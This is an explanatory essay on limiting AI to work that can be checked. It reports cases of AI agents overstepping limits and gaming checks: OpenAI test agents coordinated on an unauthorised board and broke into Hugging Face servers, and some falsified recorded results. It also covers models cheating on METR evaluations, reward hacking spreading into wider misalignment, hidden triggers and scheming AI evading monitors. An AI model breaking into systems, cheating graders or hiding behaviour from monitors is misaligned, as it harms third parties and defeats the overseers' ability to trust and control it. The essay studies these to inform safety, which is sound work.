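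Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2025), he accepts that people may struggle to automate research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. But he suggests that models could try many ideas, and people could keep the interesting findings and have models replicate them many times. He argues that automating the engineering alone would let human researchers get much more done. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues support his view of the engineering. Replication protects against flukes, but not against errors in an assumption that every replication shares. In the example of the ten studies, the 5% chance would remain however often researchers repeated them.

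### When to trust an AI's judgement

If these methods fall short, people may eventually have to accept some of an AI's conclusions based on what they know about the AI. Carlsmith compares this with a detective who believes an alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could easily invent it.

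There is a serious case for deferring to AI at some point. People are not very good at conceptual questions. If an AI had shown better judgement than the best human experts, letting those experts overrule it would make decisions less safe. People are also slow, and if AI speeds up capabilities research, a few hundred human researchers may not be able to keep up.

An AI could earn some trust on questions whose answers people already know. For example, researchers could hide dangerous flaws in 50 of 100 models and ask the AI which models had them. If it got all 100 right, they could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar models was below about 3%. But the next generation of AI may not be similar to the models in the test, and an AI that wanted to mislead the researchers could answer honestly during the test and lie later, when they were relying on its answer.

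Small risks also build up when each generation of AI assesses the next. If each assessment has a 2% chance of letting a dangerous AI through, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Once a dangerous AI gets through, it helps to assess its successors.

People could keep control of alignment research even if AI did all of it. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or sound. Before then, AI could work without waiting for approval at each step, while people evaluated the work as it appeared and stepped in when they found a problem. This would be looser than the checkable-work rule, because some results would affect later research before anyone had checked them.

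If the available AI might be scheming, Carlsmith would prefer a different plan, such as slowing down AI development. If people used the AI anyway, he thinks they would need very strong checks on its results and ways to stop it from escaping or holding back its best work. He is more hopeful about getting useful experiments from such an AI than useful conceptual work. But he notes that even with experiments, scientists have little experience judging research by someone actively trying to sabotage it. He would want people to rely on such an AI only until they had done enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

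## What can go wrong while a general model does only checkable work?

Under a deployment restriction, the developer has a general model but accepts only work that passes a check. Suppose an AI spends six hours on a proof and Lean accepts it. The proof is correct, but Lean would have accepted it even if the AI had spent five of those hours breaking into a hospital's computers to use their processing power.

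A model under this restriction could lead to harm in four ways. It could do damage while it works. It could get bad work accepted by exploiting a flaw in the checker. It could learn to cheat because of faulty rewards in training, and then behave badly in other situations too. People could also steal or misuse the model, because it still has all its abilities.

### Damage while the model works

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, known as a flag. A program marks the result. The flag serves the same purpose as the blue banana in Shulman's example, because in principle only someone who had broken in could produce it.

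OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to communicate, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

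METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had impossible tasks, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and thought the scorer would also examine how they got the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face to get past that check. OpenAI's version checked only the flags and would have accepted the generated ones, so the attack did not raise their scores.

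The attack wouldn't have shown up in the scores either. OpenAI learned of its agents' activity from a security alert on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined because they expected the attack to help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

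METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and no access to the main model involved. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI that they say was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted there. The numbers and the account of the agents' motives are therefore estimates, but the break-in itself is not in doubt.

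The conditions were also unusually risky. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and had left out many of its public products' safeguards. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. An AI that calculates tax bills would have less reason to attack anything. But finding security holes is among the most useful work the checkable-work rule would permit, and it requires the skills these agents misused.

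Supporters of the restriction could reply that operators should watch the AI as well as check its results. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring is process-focused verification, which the restriction was supposed to make less necessary.

Monitoring also requires trustworthy records and people who act on them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. All the cases it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out cases it had missed. OpenAI staff noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this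 was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one model continued after recognising that its target was real. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against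 real people and organisations.

### Cheating that the checker counts as success

If a model can cheat on a test, the test may also mislead us about what the model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

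The result depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model honestly solves five of ten tasks, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% (five out of seven) if METR discards those attempts. Differences like these can greatly change the estimated time horizon, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

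| How METR treats cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks reliably measure |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but only when the cheating is detected. A company that counted every pass, including those achieved by cheating, would get the highest figure and might give the AI projects far beyond what it could do without cheating.

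METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so visible, because this visibility suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, since the model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Bad habits that spread

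Researchers have found that when a model is rewarded for cheats that the checker misses, its misbehavior can spread beyond cheating on tests. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training models on insecure code made them misaligned more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect in its own production training. Depending on the version of the experiment, models learned about ways to cheat on coding tests either from their instructions or from specially written documents added to their training. They then practised on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that in unrelated tests, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals,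 and pretended to be aligned.

The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheats on the tests, but this doesn't lead to other misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to be a rule-breaker, and cheating that its instructions allow doesn't break any rules. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar elsewhere, because the rules allow it.

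In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and measured misalignment in ten ways, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Learning to cheat raised the average misalignment score. Models that had received inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

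Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem before training the model on the coding problems. They first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, the opposite of what a developer relying on its stated views would have expected. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

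Golechha and colleagues at AISI tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open models of several sizes. The models regularly learned to cheat, but their misalignment was neither consistent nor high across the tests. One model framed a colleague in 27% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of the general questions that Betley's team used. Jose and Stastny note that the AISI team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

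The AISI team also found that when training penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, the model sometimes learned to cheat while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem properly. A monitor that looked only for incriminating reasoning could miss this cheating.

Bad habits can also stay hidden until something in a prompt resembles the training. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when users said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip. In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The model behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. Inoculation prompts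 had a similar weakness, since instructions that resembled them, even ones with the opposite meaning, could later trigger misalignment.

These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic's study used reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear. If it also occurs in large commercial models, it would be especially serious under the checkable-work rule. If a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and people then used it only for coding, it would constantly receive prompts like the ones it learned from.

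Removing every opportunity to cheat would be difficult. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa (2026) used an environment where a model could either solve a math problem or tamper with the test. When just 1% of the examples a model first learned from showed cheating, cheating returned during later reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want, not a product of particular training choices. Better checkers should still help, because they would reward fewer cheats.

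OpenAI's investigation gives some evidence that habits of this kind matter outside experiments. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that graded their work, and training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this training may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the later test, but hasn't shown that the model would have behaved properly without it.

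### Theft and misuse

Someone who copies the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can run the model without the checker and ask it for anything. An employee with access could do the same without stealing anything.

Some misuse is checkable work, so the rule would allow it. A criminal who asks an AI for a way into a bank's computers can check the result by trying it. A good check protects the person who ordered the work but not necessarily anyone else, so the developer also has to control who may use the model and for what purpose.

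After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and began tightening access to its models' weights. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Anyone can download an open-source model, so guarding one company's weights would then protect people much less. If training could produce a useful model that had never learned to attack computers, that model would be less dangerous if its weights were stolen.

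### Taking away the tools

Supporters of the restriction have a simpler answer to much of this, which is to have the AI return only text, such as a proof or a program, and give it no access to the internet or to any software. Operators would then check its output on a separate computer. An AI limited in this way could not have joined the message board or sent anything to Hugging Face.

Removing the AI's tools removes most of the ways it could do damage while it works. It also stops the AI from probing the checker in private or tampering with it, although the AI could still submit a proof that exploits a bug in the checker. Any bad tendencies the model has would remain, but it would have fewer chances to act on them. Removing the tools doesn't protect against theft, because someone who stole the model could give it tools again.

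"No network access" has to mean no connection at all. OpenAI had turned off its agents' internet access but left them a service for installing software packages. The agents used that service to reach one another and the internet. OpenAI had tested the setup beforehand, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about.

Text can also do damage after it leaves the model. Testing a program means running it, so a hostile program could attack the computer that tests it. Even a Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean processes the proof. Operators should therefore run the checks on an isolated computer too. They should also avoid reading explanations they don't need, since an AI without tools could still use them to persuade someone to give it tools.

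How much useful work would remain depends on how often the AI needs to try something and see what happens:

| Permitted work | What an AI without tools could do | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Write a complete proof for operators to check | Help from Lean along the way, which matters most for long proofs |
| A small function with good tests | Write the function | The AI's ability to run it and fix its own mistakes |
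| Repairing a known security hole | Write a repair from the code that operators supply | Repairs that require exploring a very large program |
| New alloys or drug molecules | Propose candidates for a laboratory to test | Very little, because the laboratory does the slow part |
| Finding unknown security holes | Read code and point out suspicious passages | Testing a running system, and confirming most of the holes |
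| Experiments on aligning models | Suggest methods for people to try | Hundreds of quick trials without a person involved |
| Running pumps or a power grid | Write a control program for people to verify in advance | Adjustments by the AI as conditions change |

Operators can recover some of the lost ability by asking for several answers. If an AI without tools has a 20% chance of writing a correct proof, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of producing at least one. This requires more computing time but no feedback. Repeated attempts help much less with a repair that takes fifty small steps, each depending on what the last one revealed.

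They could also pass error messages back to the AI by hand. This would help it correct its work, but it would also tell a hostile AI more about the checker. Passing messages by hand would be slow, so they would be strongly tempted to automate it. The automatic connection would then be a tool, and somebody would have to make sure it carried only error messages.

A less restrictive option is to give the AI a sealed computer that contains only the tools for one task, such as Lean or a set of tests, and to erase it afterwards. The AI could then try things and learn from the results, which would recover much of the lost coding work and some of the experiments. But people would again depend on the seal. A formally verified kernel such as seL4 could strengthen it, though the kernel's proof doesn't cover a connection that somebody left open by mistake.

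## Could training give a system only the checkable skills?

Withholding tools from a model does not remove its abilities, so anyone who stole it would get all of them. Restricting its training is meant to prevent this, since someone who stole an AI that had only learned to prove theorems would get only a theorem prover. To build such a system, developers would have to keep other abilities out during training or remove them permanently afterwards. They can now do this fairly well for a single subject, but excluding everything outside a list of permitted skills is much harder.

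### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If nothing in that text explains how to make a virus more infectious, the model shouldn't know how, unless it can work it out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining text. In a milder version, a small AI read the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing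 power as training.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about it. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000.

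That is a large improvement, but a training run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be getting the text to train on, since the relatively harmless text and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle could stop an amateur, but probably not a government that had stolen the model.

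A more precise filter removes individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to keep the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filter worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger than these.

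However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well. An AI that can search the web could therefore get round the filter by looking things up. Filtering works best on a model without web access, though a capable enough model might still deduce some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

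Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, it would be very hard to filter out persuasion, deception or strategy. People persuade and deceive one another in novels, court reports, histories and family letters, and a developer who removed all of that would have little ordinary writing left.

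The method could also serve people with worse aims. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, points out that a filter can remove a historical event as easily as a weapon recipe. More sophisticated filters can remove a whole viewpoint. Whoever maintains the list of forbidden subjects would have considerable power over what people can learn from AI.

### Taking knowledge out afterwards

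Developers would often prefer to remove knowledge from a finished model, because training a new one is expensive. Methods for doing this are called unlearning. One of them, RMU, retrains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces internal activity close to random noise, while other text produces the usual activity.

The results don't last. Rathi and Radford found that restoring their largest model's medical knowledge took one-thirteenth as much text after RMU as after the strictest word-by-word filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, even though that training wasn't meant to undo it. This is probably because retraining mostly hides an ability and leaves it intact.

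Unlike filtering, circuit breaking can stop a model from using a forbidden passage that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using both, although none of their models resisted an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the passage.

A more thorough approach is to train a new model to imitate one that has been through unlearning. The new model starts from random weights and learns only from the old one's outputs, so the hidden ability may not transfer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on small models with English and Korean text and with arithmetic. Rathi and Radford report that such a copy can match a model trained only on harmless data. The drawback is that the developer has to train a second model.

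Developers can also plan for removal from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training in which text on a chosen subject mainly changes one set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. Maiwald and colleagues note that this would give a developer two models from one training run, a complete version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The model gets two small add-ons. When a monitor flags an attempt, perhaps because the model cheated, training changes only one of them, and the developer deletes that add-on after training. This could help remove bad habits that models learn from faulty tests, but it still needs a monitor that recognises at least some of the cheating.

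### Systems built for one job

The simplest way to keep an AI from learning persuasion is to train it on something other than human writing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured. It can't write a letter or plan a campaign. Laboratories can also check its predictions by measuring the proteins' structures.

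The same approach has worked in mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its language model learned only from computer-generated geometry problems, and a separate program worked through the logical steps. This is close to what supporters of the training restriction want, though olympiad geometry is a very small part of mathematics.

Single-domain systems need data in a suitable form. Laboratories took decades to measure those protein structures, and most trades have no comparable collection. Much checkable work also depends on understanding people. To repair a company's payroll program, an AI has to understand comments in the code, a bug report and probably a complaint from the accounts department.

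A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own field. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn only from protein sequences, which could help biologists make medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. They trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. When tested on predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

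Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Retraining that cost no more than about $80 restored even the largest model's ability to model viral proteins.

The amount of retraining needed to restore a filtered subject may rise with model size. In these protein models, larger versions needed more retraining, even as a share of their original training. For language models, Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as the models grew. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much retraining it would take to restore a filtered subject in a leading commercial model.

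A developer who already has a general model can try to extract one skill from it. In distillation, the general model answers many questions of one kind, such as how to arrange the parts of a chip, and a smaller model learns to imitate the answers. In a 2015 report on "intelligence distillation", Drexler proposed compressing an AI's ability to learn into a system so compact that little other knowledge could come with it. People would then teach that system only what a particular job required. He wanted to measure how much information passed into it, because a small enough amount leaves little room for a hidden plan.

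Ordinary code would be even easier to inspect. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that AI safety researchers published in 2025, includes converting what a neural network has learned into code that people can verify. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on the same step. The conversion is feasible for a skill like sorting a list but much harder for recognising a face, because nobody knows a short set of rules for recognising faces.

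### Drexler's services and Aguirre's three properties

The services that Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* would also help engineers develop new services. The system as a whole could then learn to do almost anything, although no single service would have a goal beyond finishing its task. Drexler thought a service could still have broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, including how people lie, but its only task can still be translation.

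Drexler's proposal therefore limits what each system does more than what it knows. Someone could also get around this limit by connecting the services, because a program that can plan and call on a thousand narrow services has broad abilities even if none of its parts does. Drexler expected specialised services to be a natural way to organise AI, but developers have since trained general models and used each one for translation, coding and much else.

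Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He would prohibit that combination but allow systems with one or two of these properties. For example, AlphaFold is very capable in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. He would back up the rule with limits on computing power.

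Aguirre's proposal doesn't match the checkable-work rule very well, because it limits the damage an AI could do by itself, not which results people rely on. A chatbot that only answered questions could pass his test and still give a minister bad advice about a war. A general agent that worked alone for weeks could fail it, even if people used only its proofs and checked every one.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

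Yoshua Bengio wants to remove an AI's goals but keep its knowledge. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that this design would be safe.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they may also learn to imitate human aims such as self-preservation. Before the Predictor learns from a text, a program would relabel its claims as statements by their sources. For example, "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". The Predictor then has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe, to explain why the manufacturer and others wrote what they did. Only direct evidence, such as measurements and completed proofs, counts as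 fact from the start.

The Predictor's training would never reward it for what happens after people act on a prediction. Suppose it forecasts a bank failure, customers panic, and the bank fails. If training rewarded the Predictor for being right, it could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they describe. Under Bengio's rule, the forecast has no effect on the current round of training. The bank's failure could appear in data collected later, but only as an event to explain.

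A separate program would decide what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much the answer raises the log-odds of some specified harm. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the largest allowed rise were 1, the system would not release the answer.

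The central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

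Those numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. If some feature that makes a Predictor accurate also made it scheme, *C* could be very large.

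The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or an agent that somebody builds around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must do but don't provide a finished one. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents and that the method would fall short in theory and in practice.

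LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its system would first be used to watch other companies' AI systems and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Bengio says such a guard must be at least as smart as the AI it watches, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. That would mean training it at the scale of the largest commercial models, and he hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund that training.

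Scientist AI would not fit the checkable-work rule by itself. People can score its forecasts of everyday events, but when it predicts that an action would cause a catastrophe, they can't wait to see whether it was right. They would have to trust that prediction because of how the system was trained.

### Do checkable skills spread?

Developers teach checkable skills mainly by reinforcement learning, so the training restriction could fail if practice at mathematics also made a model better at other things.

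Training on one kind of task sometimes improves a model's performance on others. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small models trained on mathematics also improved at general reasoning and at writing code. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six kinds of task and found that models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they practised something else, but gained much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers' explanation is that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and almost any practice brought it out.

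Other results point to narrower effects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped models with puzzles but often made them worse at coding. Training on coding improved most other test results for a model that already followed instructions. It could hurt a model that had only been pretrained, partly because the model kept answering in a rigid, code-like format that the marking program couldn't read. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found clear gains on related tasks of the same kind, from 6.3 percentage points in arithmetic to 11.7 in algebra.

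The pattern may arise because practice carries over best between subjects that use similar reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) labelled the steps in models' reasoning and measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, where 0 means no difference. Mathematics and code differed by 0.18, while code and subjects that depend on knowledge differed by 0.69.

All these gains were on tests that a computer can mark. They show that checkable skills can improve one another, which supporters of the restriction would welcome, but they provide little evidence about whether a model that practises proofs also becomes better at manipulating people. Betley's experiment with insecure code is a reason for caution, because narrow training changed how the model behaved in conversations unrelated to code.

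If practice mostly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, filtering the pretraining data should limit what practice can bring out. Researchers could test this by giving the same mathematics training to two models, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing how much each improves on the subject the filter removed.

Even a perfect filter would leave the dangerous skills that permitted work requires. For example, restricting training could keep a security-testing AI from learning about biological viruses, but the AI would still need to know how to hack to do its job.

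### Choosing between the restrictions

| | Deployment restriction | Training restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | People relying on work that nobody has checked | Use of abilities the model never learned, even by a thief |
| What it leaves open | Damage while the model works, theft, and misuse by insiders | Misuse of the permitted skills, and abilities that filters miss or the model works out |
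| Whether someone can undo it | Yes, at once, by using the model without the checker | Yes, by retraining. This took under $100 of computing in the cases studied, plus suitable data |
| How an outsider could confirm it | Inspect the records of what the model did and which results people used | Examine the training data, then try to teach the model the missing subject and see how quickly it learns |
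| What usefulness people lose | All uncheckable work, though they could allow it later | The excluded subjects, and some skill in neighbouring ones |

An outsider can confirm a training restriction more directly than a deployment restriction because the evidence is in the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that if many kinds of attempt fail to bring out an ability, that is strong evidence the model lacks it. But another attacker might know a better method. To confirm a deployment restriction, an outsider has to watch the developer continuously, and the developer could keep an unrecorded copy of the model.

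Restricting a model's training and restricting its use work well together because they fail in different ways. A developer could filter out subjects that are very dangerous and rarely needed, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. It could then train the model on checkable tasks and test whether other abilities had grown. Once in use, the model would have no internet access, and people would accept only results that passed a check. If the filter had missed something, the lack of access would limit the damage. If someone stole the model, they would at least have to find the filtered data and retrain the model on it.

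Filtering also makes it possible to give a model knowledge temporarily, for one job. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give its model access to a database on a dangerous subject only when a trusted user is asking. A vaccine laboratory could supply the papers its project needs, check the designs the model produces, and then erase the session, so the model would not have that knowledge for the next user.

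## What would the restriction cost those who adopt it?

A developer or firm that follows the rule gives up the work that nobody can check and pays for checks on the rest. Its loss depends mainly on how much work the rule excludes, and is much larger if it follows the rule alone than if everyone does.

### A simple model

If AI cuts the cost of every task to a tenth, a firm that uses AI for everything gets 10 times as much output for its money.

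Suppose the rule lets AI do only 60% of the work, measured by what the work used to cost. Of every $100 of work, people still do $40 at the old price, and AI does the other $60 for $6. The total cost falls to $46, so output per dollar is about 2.2 times what it was (1 ÷ 0.46).

If checking costs 20% of what the permitted tasks originally cost, and the AI does those tasks for almost nothing, the same work costs $52 ($40 for the other tasks plus $12 for checking), and output rises to about 1.9 times its original level. If the AI costs a tenth of the original price of those tasks, the total is $58 and output rises to about 1.7 times its original level.

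With nearly free generation, a permitted share *p* and a checking cost *c*, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *c*):

| Permitted share of work | Checking costs 20% | Checking costs 10% | Checking costs 5% | Checking is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

Until the rule permits nearly all the work, the share it permits affects output more than the cost of checking does. If it permits 60%, even free checks raise output only from 1.9 to 2.5 times its original level, because the people doing the other 40% cost as much as before. Permitting 80% would raise output more, even if checking got no cheaper.

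Lowering the cost of checks would also increase the share of work that is permitted, because more work would count as checkable. If halving that cost raised the share from 60% to 80%, the output multiple would rise from 1.9 to 3.6.

The comparison with a tenfold gain overstates the unrestricted firm's advantage, because that firm would check some of its work anyway and pay for mistakes in the rest. Suppose it checks the same 60%, and mistakes in the unchecked 40% cost half as much as that work used to. It pays $10 for the AI, $12 for checks and $20 for mistakes, for a total of $42, compared with $58 for the restricted firm. If the mistakes cost 90% as much as the unchecked work used to, the two firms would pay the same.

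The task ratings by Tomei and Klein Teeselink allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. If all tasks now cost the same, an unrestricted AI that did the 56% of tasks that don't require a body, at a tenth of the current cost, would double output per dollar. An AI restricted to the 14% to 28% of tasks that also score well for verification would raise output per dollar by 11% to 24%, assuming that checking each task added 20% of its current cost. The ratings are rough, but the result suggests that the restriction could eliminate most of the gain.

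### Gwern's case for a large loss

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that an AI that acts will beat one that only advises people.

The economic reason to remove human overseers is that they are slow. If an overseer takes up half the time of each decision in share trading, a faster trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. A rival without an overseer has no such limit. But removing the overseer is dangerous. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software. Gwern thinks firms will accept such risks because speed is so valuable to them.

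People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

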